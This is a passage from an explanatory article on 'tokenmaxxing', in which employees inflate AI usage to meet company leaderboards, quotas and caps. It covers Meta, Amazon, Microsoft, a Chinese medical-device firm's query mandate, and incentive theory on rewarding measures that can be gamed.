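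Accounts differ on whether the top user's 281 billion tokens was a total for those 30 days or a daily average, but a total seems more likely. Munis priced this person's use at $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens, which is correct only if 281 billion is the total. Huang and colleagues also give roughly 280 billion as one person's part of the 30-day figure. Munis wrote that the person "averaged" 281 billion, which suggests a daily figure, but that would come to 8.4 trillion tokens over the period, or 14% of the company's entire use.

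Figures from OpenAI also indicate that 281 billion tokens was the monthly total, not a daily one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's own top user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Munis mentions a higher peak of 210 billion in one week in March, or 30 billion a day, but a daily figure of 281 billion would be more than nine times that. Even as a monthly total, 281 billion is equivalent to about 94 agents running full time, at Ege Erdil's rate of 700 million tokens a week each.

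The cost is less certain. At Munis's price of $5 per million tokens, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million for the 30 days. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks discounts could have brought the real bill closer to $100 million.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many developers ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model. A single employee set up the leaderboard, which makes that guess less plausible.

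The board went offline two days after the news broke. According to its closing notice, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to concern about rewarding consumption over impact. Neither the notice nor Meta's statement, both of which are closer to the event, mentions this concern. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

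### Amazon's target and KiroRank

Amazon had two measures of AI use that gave staff different incentives. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. One real use a week was enough for a developer to count towards that target, so developers didn't have much reason to run agents all night. KiroRank scored and ranked staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers, which gave them a reason to do more than the person above them.

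*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees set agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the leaderboard, and that Amazon had to pay for the computing. Staff also raised their token counts with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents that can sort email or deploy code, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

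Amazon shut KiroRank down in May 2026, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said the board was a trial version it had never formally approved. It kept the 80% target and adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. How well this measure works depends largely on how Amazon decides which code is useful.

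### Staying above the minimum

People at the top of a leaderboard attract attention, but fear of being at the bottom may produce more filler. An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own token dashboard, told Gergely about inflating usage to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer's methods included:

- asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which was ten times slower
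- having it build a prototype of a feature the engineer never intended to develop, then throwing the prototype away
- giving an agent work that the engineer could do much faster by hand, and watching it fail

All three appear in a log as normal engineering. The engineer was also fairly new and worried about job security, which is a different motive from wanting a title.

Salesforce, the business-software company, showed staff their own AI spending on a desktop display, updated every 15 minutes, alongside the minimum they were expected to spend. One week the minimums were $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could also look up any colleague's spending. An engineer told Gergely that developers asked the AI to build products unrelated to their work, and that many checked their peers' spending so they could aim slightly above the average. If enough people do this,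 the average rises, and staying above it requires more spending even if the official minimum never changes.

### What staff believed about performance reviews

Amazon's official position was that token counts played no part in performance reviews. The Decoder reports that one employee told the Financial Times, "Managers are looking at it", and another described intense pressure to use the tools. Both accounts could be accurate, because a manager can form an opinion from a dashboard without entering a number in a review.

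Staff can't easily check what influences a manager, and filler costs them little when the employer pays for the tokens. Even a small chance that a low count will hurt their careers may therefore make filler worthwhile. Wider fears about work add to the pressure. LeadDev reported that Amazon employees had complained in an open letter of higher expectations, tighter deadlines and AI projects with little purpose. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, found in early 2026 that one in three workers worldwide was at least moderately concerned that AI at their organisation would cost them their job within a year.

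Meta's leaderboard offered only titles, but Munis reports that the company's new review system offered top performers bonuses of 200% or more. Its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, according to Munis. Impact isn't the same as token use, but employees who wanted to demonstrate impact had no list of results as visible as the public list of tokens.

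Duolingo, the language-learning company, went further in 2025 and made AI use a performance measure. Employees objected that this promoted AI for its own sake, and the company dropped the measure. SHRM reports that its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, explained that doing the job well mattered most, and that where AI couldn't help, "we're not going to force you". Such a clear statement removes a doubt that Amazon's staff still had, but it isn't evidence of whether the abandoned measure had improved anyone's work.

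### A law firm's million prompts

Shoosmiths avoided many of these pressures by rewarding the whole firm together. It promised a £1m bonus for reaching a million prompts, with monthly updates on progress (Shoosmiths, 2025). Staff reached the target more than four months early. About 1,300 people were eligible, according to City AM's *Shoosmiths to give staff extra £1m after hitting AI target*, so an equal split would give each around £770.

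On that basis, each prompt was worth less than a tenth of a penny to its sender, so nobody had a good financial reason to write a script that sent prompts overnight. The money can't have been a strong direct motive for ordinary use either. Publicity, the monthly updates, training and the general spread of AI may all have increased use more. Jackson told City AM that incentives of this kind "absolutely" work, but the early finish doesn't show how many prompts the scheme added, because there was no similar firm without a bonus to compare it with.

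The Law Gazette reported that staff used Copilot for tasks such as checking emails, summarising and research, and that the payout also depended on the firm meeting financial targets. Trainees and associates sent most of the prompts, while partners used the tool much less. Jackson thought this appropriate because partners supervise other people's work and should check it themselves. His explanation is reasonable, and it means an equal prompt quota for every role would have been a mistake.

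Shoosmiths set aside another £1m for the following year and changed what it rewarded. Staff now work towards certificates at four levels, from a basic understanding of AI and its risks to leading the firm's use of it. Certificates are a better measure of skill than prompt counts, but they are still a proxy, and people can study for one without changing how they work.

### What surveys add

Accounts from individual engineers can't show how common these practices are. LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, found in its AI Impact Report 2026 that 58% of respondents worked at organisations that measured AI's impact by token use. It also found that 57% considered this ineffective for judging real value, and only 19% rated tokenmaxxing as effective. At least 15% of respondents therefore worked somewhere that used a measure they considered ineffective. LeadDev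 gave no sample size with these figures, and an organisation may measure tokens without rewarding anyone for using them.

Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics, surveyed 1,000 US workers and found that 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or managers, while 45% felt under pressure to use AI tools, according to ITPro's *Faking it*. Exaggeration was more likely where employers had set mandates or where people felt judged on their use of AI. People can exaggerate to a manager without using any tokens, so the 48% does not measure how many run filler tasks. Visier also benefits when employers worry that they don't know what their staff are doing. The link with mandates fits the engineers' accounts, but employers may also introduce mandates where staff were already hiding how little they used AI.

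Huang and colleagues are more sceptical that the problem is widespread. They argue that the famous cases came from poor incentives and weak oversight at a few companies, and report that they didn't find the same problem elsewhere. Their firm forecasts strong growth in AI spending, so it has some interest in calling the waste rare. Even so, companies with small AI budgets probably had little tokenmaxxing, because their staff had few tokens to waste.

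### From leaderboards to spending caps

By the middle of 2026, the cost of AI had led many employers to reconsider encouraging its use. Huang and colleagues report that Uber spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said of the connection between more tokens and more useful features, "That link is not there yet" (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also limiting use. Prices per token had fallen steeply, but agents call a model so many times that companies' total bills had tripled. LeadDev reports that Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, told staff that tokenmaxxing was "not what we are optimizing for" and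 warned that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions.

Companies' limits on AI spending varied widely. Huang and colleagues found a cap of $250 per employee a month at a large aerospace manufacturer, $500 at a drug company, and about $2,000 at the software firm Workday and the payments firm Stripe. A cybersecurity company set $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. When employees there exceed the limit, their manager gets an alert and talks to them, but they can keep working. At the aerospace company, some heavy users spent their monthly allowance in four days and at first had no way to ask for more.

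A cap uses the same number as a leaderboard and can cause a similar problem in reverse. In the worked scheme without a judge, the firm loses $20 a month on a worker who has 40 genuine sessions and 160 filler sessions. A cap of 40 sessions turns this loss into a gain of $60. But if a colleague has 120 genuine sessions and 80 filler sessions, the firm gains $140 from that colleague without the cap and only $60 with it. The cap therefore adds $80 on one worker and removes $80 on the other, so the firm saves nothing overall, although its reported usage falls by 80%.

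Employees also change their behavior in response to caps. Those with Microsoft's business subscription can use its standard Copilot chatbot without limit, so some draft their ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Huang and colleagues describe this as gaming, but it may be the thrift the employer wanted if the standard chatbot does the job well enough.

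Token counts are a poor measure of value but a fairly good measure of cost, especially after adjusting for the price of each model. They therefore suit a cap, which is meant to control cost, better than a leaderboard, and a cap gives nobody a reason to produce filler. Managers repeat the leaderboard's mistake when they treat low spending as evidence of good work or give everyone the same limit regardless of what they do. SHRM reports that Accenture, the consulting firm, tried to target the waste more directly by asking staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations. This leaves demanding work unrestricted, but it assumes that managers know in advance which tasks AI should do.

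### Amazon keeps its flawed metrics

Amazon didn't impose token caps, but its engineering leaders warned about such targets in a memo on the role of software engineers, which the company circulated internally in September 2026 and published on 27 October. They wrote that everyone knew "how deeply flawed" measures such as token use, AI adoption and numbers of code changes were, and that turning these into targets could raise costs and make software more complex. They also wrote that engineers could appropriately use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. The memo's wording therefore doesn't support TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*, which presents it as a move away from such metrics.

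They argued mainly that the metrics had correlated well with the results that matter, and they expected this to continue for some time. Results can take years to appear and are hard to trace to one cause, so an early indicator is useful. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Capable teams may adopt AI sooner, and the leaders' evidence was partly that teams with low output metrics were falling behind. If those metrics include code changes, AI can raise them without a matching rise in finished software, as Demirer and colleagues found. A correlation from a period when some staff were running needless agents is also a poor guide to how well the metrics will track results next year.

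The advice to managers was more careful. Tilo reports that managers were told to look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to find out why they weren't using AI effectively, and teams around the 90th percentile, to check whether heavy use was producing matching gains in delivery. As at Shopify, the usage figures were a reason for someone to investigate. The leaders also wrote that when AI doesn't help with someone's work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and asked engineers to record the reasons and tell their manager.

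That assurance addresses the fear behind much of the filler, but the memo left unclear whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions. Engineers can now justify a low count, but they don't have to explain a high one unless their team's use is high enough to attract a manager's attention. The safest choice may therefore still be to use slightly more AI than average.

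## A quota of 200 queries a month and how employees met it

Finding out how much of a company's AI use is filler requires looking at the queries. Gong and colleagues could do this at the Chinese medical-device company with the monthly quota because the company's AI assistant had stored every query.

The company built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models, added its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and opened it to employees outside production on 1 March 2025. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. Few people tried it, and on 31 March the chief executive's office announced the quota of 200 queries a month. The RMB 200 fine for repeated misses was about 7% of the average employee's monthly performance pay.

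### First use

The share of employees who had sent at least one query rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% at the end of April and 59.1% at the end of June. About twice as many people started in April as in March, so the quota very probably caused much of the rise. Its exact effect is unknown because it applied to every branch at once, leaving no group for comparison. April was also only the tool's second month, and some employees would have started using it anyway.

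The same figures mean that, after three months under the rule, about 41% of employees had never sent a query. Either the company enforced the rule loosely, or many people preferred to risk a warning and a fine rather than take the trouble to comply.

CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes an experiment with a comparison group at a Chinese online education company. Cao Xinyu and her co-authors divided 171 sales staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an AI tool that suggested teachers for trial classes, another could not use it, and the third could choose. Staff who had to use the tool were more likely to keep using it afterwards, particularly if their conversion rate had risen in the meantime. This is good evidence that a short mandate can lead to lasting use. But each use of the tool concerned a real prospective student, so staff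 had much less room for filler than they would under a quota of open-ended queries.

The trial planned in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* offers rewards instead of threatening fines and has a control group of about 500 engineering teams. Its designers expected it to be able to detect productivity differences of about 6% or more, so it could miss a smaller benefit.

### The spike at 200

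Economists call a concentration of people at a threshold "bunching". Under the 200-query target, 12% of active employee-months ended at exactly 200 queries. An employee-month is one person's record for one month, and it is active if it includes at least one query. 95% of active employee-months ended at 220 queries or fewer, but this is weaker evidence of bunching because it includes people who stopped after only five queries. If that 95% had been spread evenly over every count from 1 to 220, each count would have held about 0.4% of the records, so exactly 200 was roughly 28 times as common as an even spread would predict.

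An even spread is only a rough benchmark. Researchers who study bunching usually fit a smooth curve to the data away from the threshold and use it to predict how many cases should lie near the threshold. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) does this for Colombian public procurement and finds that 86% of the purchases valued within 5% below the small-purchase threshold were in excess of the number predicted. Gong and colleagues did not fit such a curve, so their 12% gives the height of the spike but not how many people changed their behaviour because of the rule.

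The spike moved when the company later cut the target to 100, which is stronger evidence that the rule caused it. After the cut, 11% of active employee-months ended at exactly 100. In branches that made the change late, employees kept bunching near 200 until the new target took effect. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) relies on the same kind of evidence for a health insurance scheme. Enrollees' spending bunched at RMB 600 in 2011 and at RMB 800 in 2012, matching the reimbursement ceiling in each year. People's ordinary need for medicine or AI would be unlikely to jump to a new number just when a rule changed.

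Bunching still doesn't prove that the effort was fake. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) found in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* that marathon times bunch at round numbers such as four hours, and that explicit rewards, such as a place in the Boston Marathon, don't explain it. The published version covers almost 9.8 million finishing times. Those runners presumably ran the whole distance, and an employee with 185 real questions might likewise have found 15 more real ones to reach 200.

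The penalty may not explain why the spike was at 200. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier teaching case on the same company, reports that a first warning went only to employees below 90% of the target, or 180 queries, a detail the later paper omits. If so, someone who only wanted to avoid a warning could have stopped at 180. Some employees may not have known about the margin or trusted it, but people also respond to an official number for its own sake. *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold, 2021) found that Germans retire at the statutory ages far more often than financial incentives alone can explain.

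The case of English ambulance services shows how investigators can go from a suspicious spike to an estimate of gaming. The government wanted the services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how inspectors plotted the recorded response times and found sharp breaks at 8 minutes. Around a third of services had "corrected" times by hand. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff rounded to the nearest minute. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while some reported improvements were as large as 20%. Much of the improvement was therefore real.

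The timing of the queries at the medical-device company is also suspicious. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few workdays. This late rush shrank when the target fell. Monthly reports might cause an honest rush, but they can't easily explain why it shrank, since they would still have been due.

### Sorting the queries

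Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it exactly copied one the same employee had already sent that month, or if their language-model classifier labelled it personal or off-task. They counted all other queries as non-repeated and work-related, including the generic questions, which made up about 3% of all queries.

By this standard, 31% of queries were low quality when the target was 200, compared with 18% when it was 100. An employee who sent exactly 200 queries with the average mix would have sent 62 low-quality ones and 138 that looked like work.

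The classifier agreed well with people. Three annotators labelled 1,000 queries by hand, and the classifier's kappa against their majority verdict was 0.815. Kappa measures agreement after discounting matches expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, especially clearly work-related and generic queries. The main analysis combines those two categories, so confusing them did not affect its results.

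### Comparing branches

In July 2025 headquarters cut the monthly target to 100 queries, after branches reported that employees found 200 too time-consuming. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were typing. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took this as a guideline and waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more between August and December. The other 15 still required 200 queries at the end of the year.

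This muddle gave Gong and colleagues the comparison that the original mandate lacked. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose average use falls from 120 queries to 80 in a branch that switches, and from 120 to 110 in a branch that does not. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, so the method attributes 30 of the 40 lost queries to the switch. With many branches and dates, the calculation becomes a regression:

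Y = employee effect + month effect + β × LowerTarget + error

Y is the number of queries an employee makes in a month. The employee effect controls for lasting differences between people, and the month effect controls for anything that affected the whole company that month. LowerTarget is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to a target of 100 and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the lower target.

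The estimate is right only if the branches would have followed similar trends without the switch. Gong and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends beforehand, and nothing they measured predicted when a branch would switch. However, with only 42 branches, such tests could miss real differences. Before the cut, employees in branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did, a sizable gap even though it could easily be due to chance.

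### Where the 90% comes from

The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, about 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0 and work-related queries by 2.7. Every query belongs to exactly one of these two groups, so repeated or off-task queries made up just over 90% of the decline (25.97 of 28.69).

How firm that share is can be seen from the alternative versions of the calculation that the paper provides:

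| Version of the estimate | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Work-related | Low-quality share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 | 91% |
| Method that allows effects to differ by switching date | −31.4 | −26.7 | −4.7 | 85% |
| Month of the switch left out | −25.3 | −24.4 | −0.9 | 97% |
| Separate time trend for each branch | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 | 73% |

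In every version of the estimate, most of the lost queries were low quality, with the share ranging from about three-quarters to nearly all. The fall in work-related queries is not statistically significant in the main estimate, but it is marginally significant when each branch has its own trend.

The change in work-related queries was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.2 a month to a gain of 7.5. In the branches that switched, employees had averaged about 63 such queries a month before the cut, so the data are compatible with a loss of more than a fifth. The study therefore can't rule out that the lower target reduced useful AI use, though the evidence that it removed a lot of filler is much firmer.

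### Employees near the old target

The small average change in work-related queries also combines a fall in one group of employees with a rise in another. Gong and colleagues looked separately at employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target, the group that the quota most obviously influenced. These employees cut their use by about 59 queries a month. Of those, 39 were repeated or off-task, and 20, about a third, were queries that the classifier had accepted as work.

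The higher target may have sustained some useful activity that ended when the target did, or the 20 queries may also have been filler, written carefully enough to look like work. The log can't show which is true, because it contains the question but not what the employee did with the answer. In either case, the 90% share doesn't describe these employees.

Everyone else sent about 13 fewer low-quality queries a month and 14 more work-related ones, so their total barely changed. It seems odd that a lower quota would increase work-related queries, but employees who had given up on reaching 200 may have thought they could reach 100. If so, they may have sent some of the extra queries to meet the new quota.

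Employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate also cut their use sharply, by about 38 low-quality and 15 work-related queries a month. The quota had led them to pad their use even though they already had some interest in the tool.

More people went beyond the minimum after the cut. A quarter of active employee-months exceeded 110 queries under the new target, while only 5% had exceeded 220 under the old one. Part of that difference would have appeared even if nobody had changed their usage, because an employee who needs the assistant 150 times a month is well above a target of 100 but below a target of 200.

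### Higher sales

Gong and colleagues could measure individual output only for sales staff, just over 500 people in eight branches. These employees' monthly sales rose by 7% after the target fell, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 15%. The estimate hardly changes when any one branch is left out, and sales showed no unusual trend before the target fell.

The time saved does not easily explain an effect this large. The lower target removed about 30 queries a month for each salesperson. If someone works 160 hours a month and sells in proportion to the hours available, a 7% gain requires about 11 extra hours, or 22 minutes for every query no longer sent, but pasting in an old question takes seconds. The month-end rush may have taken time from sales staff when they most needed it, so that each lost minute reduced sales by more than usual, but hardly by enough to explain a 7% gain.

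By the paper's own figures, the better mix of queries doesn't explain most of the gain either. In months when a salesperson sent one more low-quality query, their sales were 0.025% lower on average, and in months with one more work-related query, they were 0.018% higher. Sales staff sent 28 fewer low-quality queries and two fewer work-related ones, which would predict a gain of less than 0.7%, about a tenth of the estimate. The rest could come from relief at a less irritating rule, better use of the assistant that the counts miss, or some other change in the switching branches at about the same time. With only eight branches, chance is also a serious possibility. The sales result is a good reason to doubt that more queries mean better work, but other companies shouldn't expect a 7% gain.

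The causation behind the correlations used for the prediction could also run in the other direction, since an employee with few customers to see has more time for filler queries. In the January teaching case, Gong, Li and Pu reported that a high total number of queries went with lower sales. In the September paper, that link is also negative but not statistically significant. Only the separate links for low-quality and work-related queries are significant.

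### What the classifier counted as work

The classifier's instructions treated short queries leniently. A single term from the employee's field counted as clearly work-related, and the scoring guide gave it 8 out of 10 for relevance if it was central to the person's job. An employee who sold heart valves could have earned a bonus by typing "heart valve" under the payment rule imagined earlier, which rewarded every new query with a relevance score of at least 5.

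The test for repetition was also narrow. It caught only exact copies within the same month, so adding a word was enough to avoid detection. An employee could have pasted in the same 200 different questions every month without any counting as a repeat. Gong and colleagues call the measure conservative, which is fair. The 31% is better understood as the share of obvious filler than as the share of all filler.

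Honest queries can also be counted as low quality, as when someone repeats a question because the first answer was poor. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that repeats clustered near the deadline and fell when the target fell, although the assistant had not changed. Their reply is convincing for most of the repeats, but it doesn't cover off-task queries, some of which may have been a beginner's harmless experiments. A question about cooking fish in an air fryer produces nothing for a medical-device company, but it may teach an employee how to ask a better question about a product.

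Such mistakes would cancel out of the comparison if they were equally common under both targets. They probably weren't, because a higher quota gives people more reason to write filler of every kind. In simplified form,

measured change = true change + change in labelling error

Suppose employees sent 15 filler queries a month that were mislabelled as work-related under the 200-query target, and 5 under the 100-query target. The labelling error would fall by 10, so a measured drop of 2.7 in work-related queries would mean a true rise of 7.3. The lower target would then have done more good than the paper reports. If many of the lost "repeats" were honest retries, it would have done less good.

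A classifier can be accurate overall and still have this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model's errors average zero across the sample but are slightly positive in one group and slightly negative in the other. The estimated difference between the groups is then wrong by the difference between their average errors. Gong and colleagues report a single kappa for all 1,000 queries, so readers can't tell from it whether the classifier was more lenient under one target than the other.

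Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, recommend using human labels to correct the estimate, instead of just reporting how often the model agrees with them. When they tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, labelling 250 of 5,000 bills by hand was enough to remove nearly all the bias from the model's labels. The medical-device study could apply the same correction with labelled queries from each target period. But its annotators saw the same text and job details as the classifier, so they would probably also have mistaken well-written filler for work. The researchers' second measure, which scores how closely a query's wording resembles descriptions of the company and the job, has the same weakness. To identify such filler, someone would have to ask employees why they sent a query or check whether they used the answer.

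The classifier also had an easier task than it would have had in a live reward scheme. Gong and colleagues ran it in May 2026, months after employees had sent the last of the queries. Any query had counted toward the quota, so employees had no need to disguise a repeated question or a request for a wedding speech. The kappa of 0.815 therefore applies to queries from people who weren't trying to fool the classifier. If the company had used the classifier to decide who paid the fine, employees would have had a reason to find out how little it took to pass.

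## How strongly to reward a measure that can be gamed

When the medical-device company halved its query target, it lost far more filler than useful work. This suggests that an employer can reward a flawed measure too strongly, which is an old problem in management research. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes the claims division of an insurance company. Outstanding workers got a 5% raise, ordinary ones 4%, and seriously negligent ones 3%, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. An ordinary worker could therefore gain one percentage point by doing outstanding work, but could lose four through poor attendance.

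The company got attendance, but workers gamed the attendance rule. It counted the number of absences rather than their length, so a worker close to a third absence could stay at home until the first one was more than six months old. The company also judged accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new staff learned to pay out whenever they were unsure.

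Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple numbers and their attention to whatever is most visible. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be sensible to reward one while hoping for the other. An employer that wants both bold experiments with AI and low bills faces this conflict.

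### When part of the job can't be measured

Kerr's remedy is to reward the behaviour the organisation wants, which is hard if nobody can measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher has limited time for both. In the simplest case, where pay carries no risk, their formula for the best reward amounts to

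reward = V − U × D

where V is the value of one more unit of measured work, U is the value of one unit of unmeasured work, and D is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose an AI session is worth $2 to a firm, and each extra session means an employee spends ten fewer minutes coaching a junior colleague. If those ten minutes are worth $1.50, the best reward is $0.50 a session. If they are worth $2.50, the same subtraction gives −$0.50, so the firm should discourage sessions. But an employee can lower a session count without any effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best reward can then be zero. If AI sessions make coaching easier, the firm should pay more than $2 a session.

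They also prove that a fixed wage can be best even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Suppose an employee is happy to work eight hours a day without a bonus and doesn't care how to divide the time between drafting with AI and checking the drafts. The value of the work is the hours spent drafting multiplied by the hours spent checking, so four hours of each gives a value of 16. If drafting earns any bonus, however small, the employee spends all eight hours on it and the value falls to zero.

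That result holds only if the employee is indifferent between the two tasks, and most people care enough about their work that a penny wouldn't stop them checking it. Still, the theory helps explain why bonuses tied to a formula are less common than simpler models predict. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, reaches the same conclusion about complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift effort towards whatever the employer pays for.

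An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another. For example, a firm could pay one employee for each old document converted with AI and have a colleague on a fixed salary do the reviewing. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) also finds that firms narrow jobs to limit gaming, but that they have less reason to do so when moral standards motivate their workers.

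### Baker's model

The economist George Baker studied a measure that registers both useful and useless effort, first in a 1992 paper and later in a simpler model. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version with two kinds of effort, a₁ and a₂. Here they can stand for genuine use and filler:

value to the firm = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

pay = salary + b × measure

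cost of effort = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

Each f is the value to the firm of one unit of that effort, each g is how much that unit adds to the measure, and b is the reward rate. Because of the squares, the first bit of effort is almost no burden to the worker, and each further bit is a greater burden. Random noise affects both value and measure, but it averages out and doesn't change what a worker does unless the worker dislikes risk.

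The worker adds genuine effort until the extra pay, bg₁, equals the extra cost, a₁, and does the same for filler. So a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Neither expression contains f, because a worker who cares only about pay has no reason to consider what the effort is worth to the firm.

The surplus is the value to the firm minus the cost of the worker's effort. Pay cancels out, since the worker receives what the firm spends. Substituting the worker's choices gives

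surplus = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

The first term grows in proportion to b and the second with its square, so the surplus rises, reaches a peak and then falls. The peak is at

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

and the surplus there is

½(f₁² + f₂²) cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, cos²θ is 1 and the firm loses nothing by using the measure. If they are at right angles, cos²θ is 0 and no reward for the measure does any good.

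Suppose a unit of genuine effort is worth 2 and a unit of filler is worth nothing, so f = (2, 0). A simple usage count rises by 1 for each unit of either, so g = (1, 1).

| Reward rate | Genuine effort | Filler effort | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
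| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

With a perfect measure, the worker would put in 2 units of genuine effort and no filler, for a surplus of 2. The best reward for the usage count achieves half of that surplus. A rate of 2 pays the full value of genuine effort and draws the ideal amount of it, but also draws enough filler to eliminate the surplus.

In this model, the surplus always falls to zero at twice the best rate. Setting the rate at half the best level keeps three-quarters of the maximum surplus, while setting it at three times the best level causes a loss three times the size of that maximum. A designer unsure of the best rate should therefore choose a low one.

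Two papers on AI theory make similar arguments about how hard a system should pursue a flawed goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, for a goal specified with limited information, some proxy improves on current performance as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This result, called Goldilocks' law, doesn't mean that every proxy is suitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. An employer with a usage count is in an easier position, since it can start with a small reward and see what staff do.

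### Better measures, risk and the firm's share

Suppose the firm adds a judge that gives a unit of filler only a fifth of the credit it gives a unit of genuine effort, so g = (1, 0.2). The best rate and the surplus both rise from 1 to about 1.92, and this surplus is 96% of the ideal. If the firm added the judge but kept the rate at 1, the surplus would be 1.48. A large part of the benefit of a good judge therefore comes from being able to offer a stronger reward, which also gives people more reason to fool the judge.

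Even a mediocre judge that gives filler half credit raises the best possible surplus to 1.6, recovering 60% of what the firm lost by using a simple count. Reducing the credit from a fifth to zero would add only 0.08. With these numbers, a firm that already has a good judge would have little reason to spend much on perfecting it.

Unpredictable pay is a separate reason for a weak reward. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by these two properties, distortion and risk. If r is how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure, the best rate becomes

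b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂² + rσ²)

For the simple usage count, rσ² = 2 would cut the best rate from 1 to 0.5. Employees whose token counts depend heavily on which project they get may well dislike having their pay depend on those counts.

The best rate maximises the combined gain of the firm and the worker, but the firm can keep that gain only if it can cut the salary when it adds the bonus. An AI bonus usually comes on top of an existing salary. In the first example, at a rate of 1, the firm pays 2 and receives 2 in value, so the worker keeps the whole surplus. A firm that can't cut the salary makes the most profit, 0.5, at a rate of 0.5.

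### When a small reward is worse than none

The case for weak rewards assumes that the first bit of genuine effort costs almost nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if even a small amount of effort has a real cost, a reward must reach a certain level before it has any effect. In the worked scheme, each genuine session, including the first, costs the worker $0.30 of effort, and each filler session costs $0.05.

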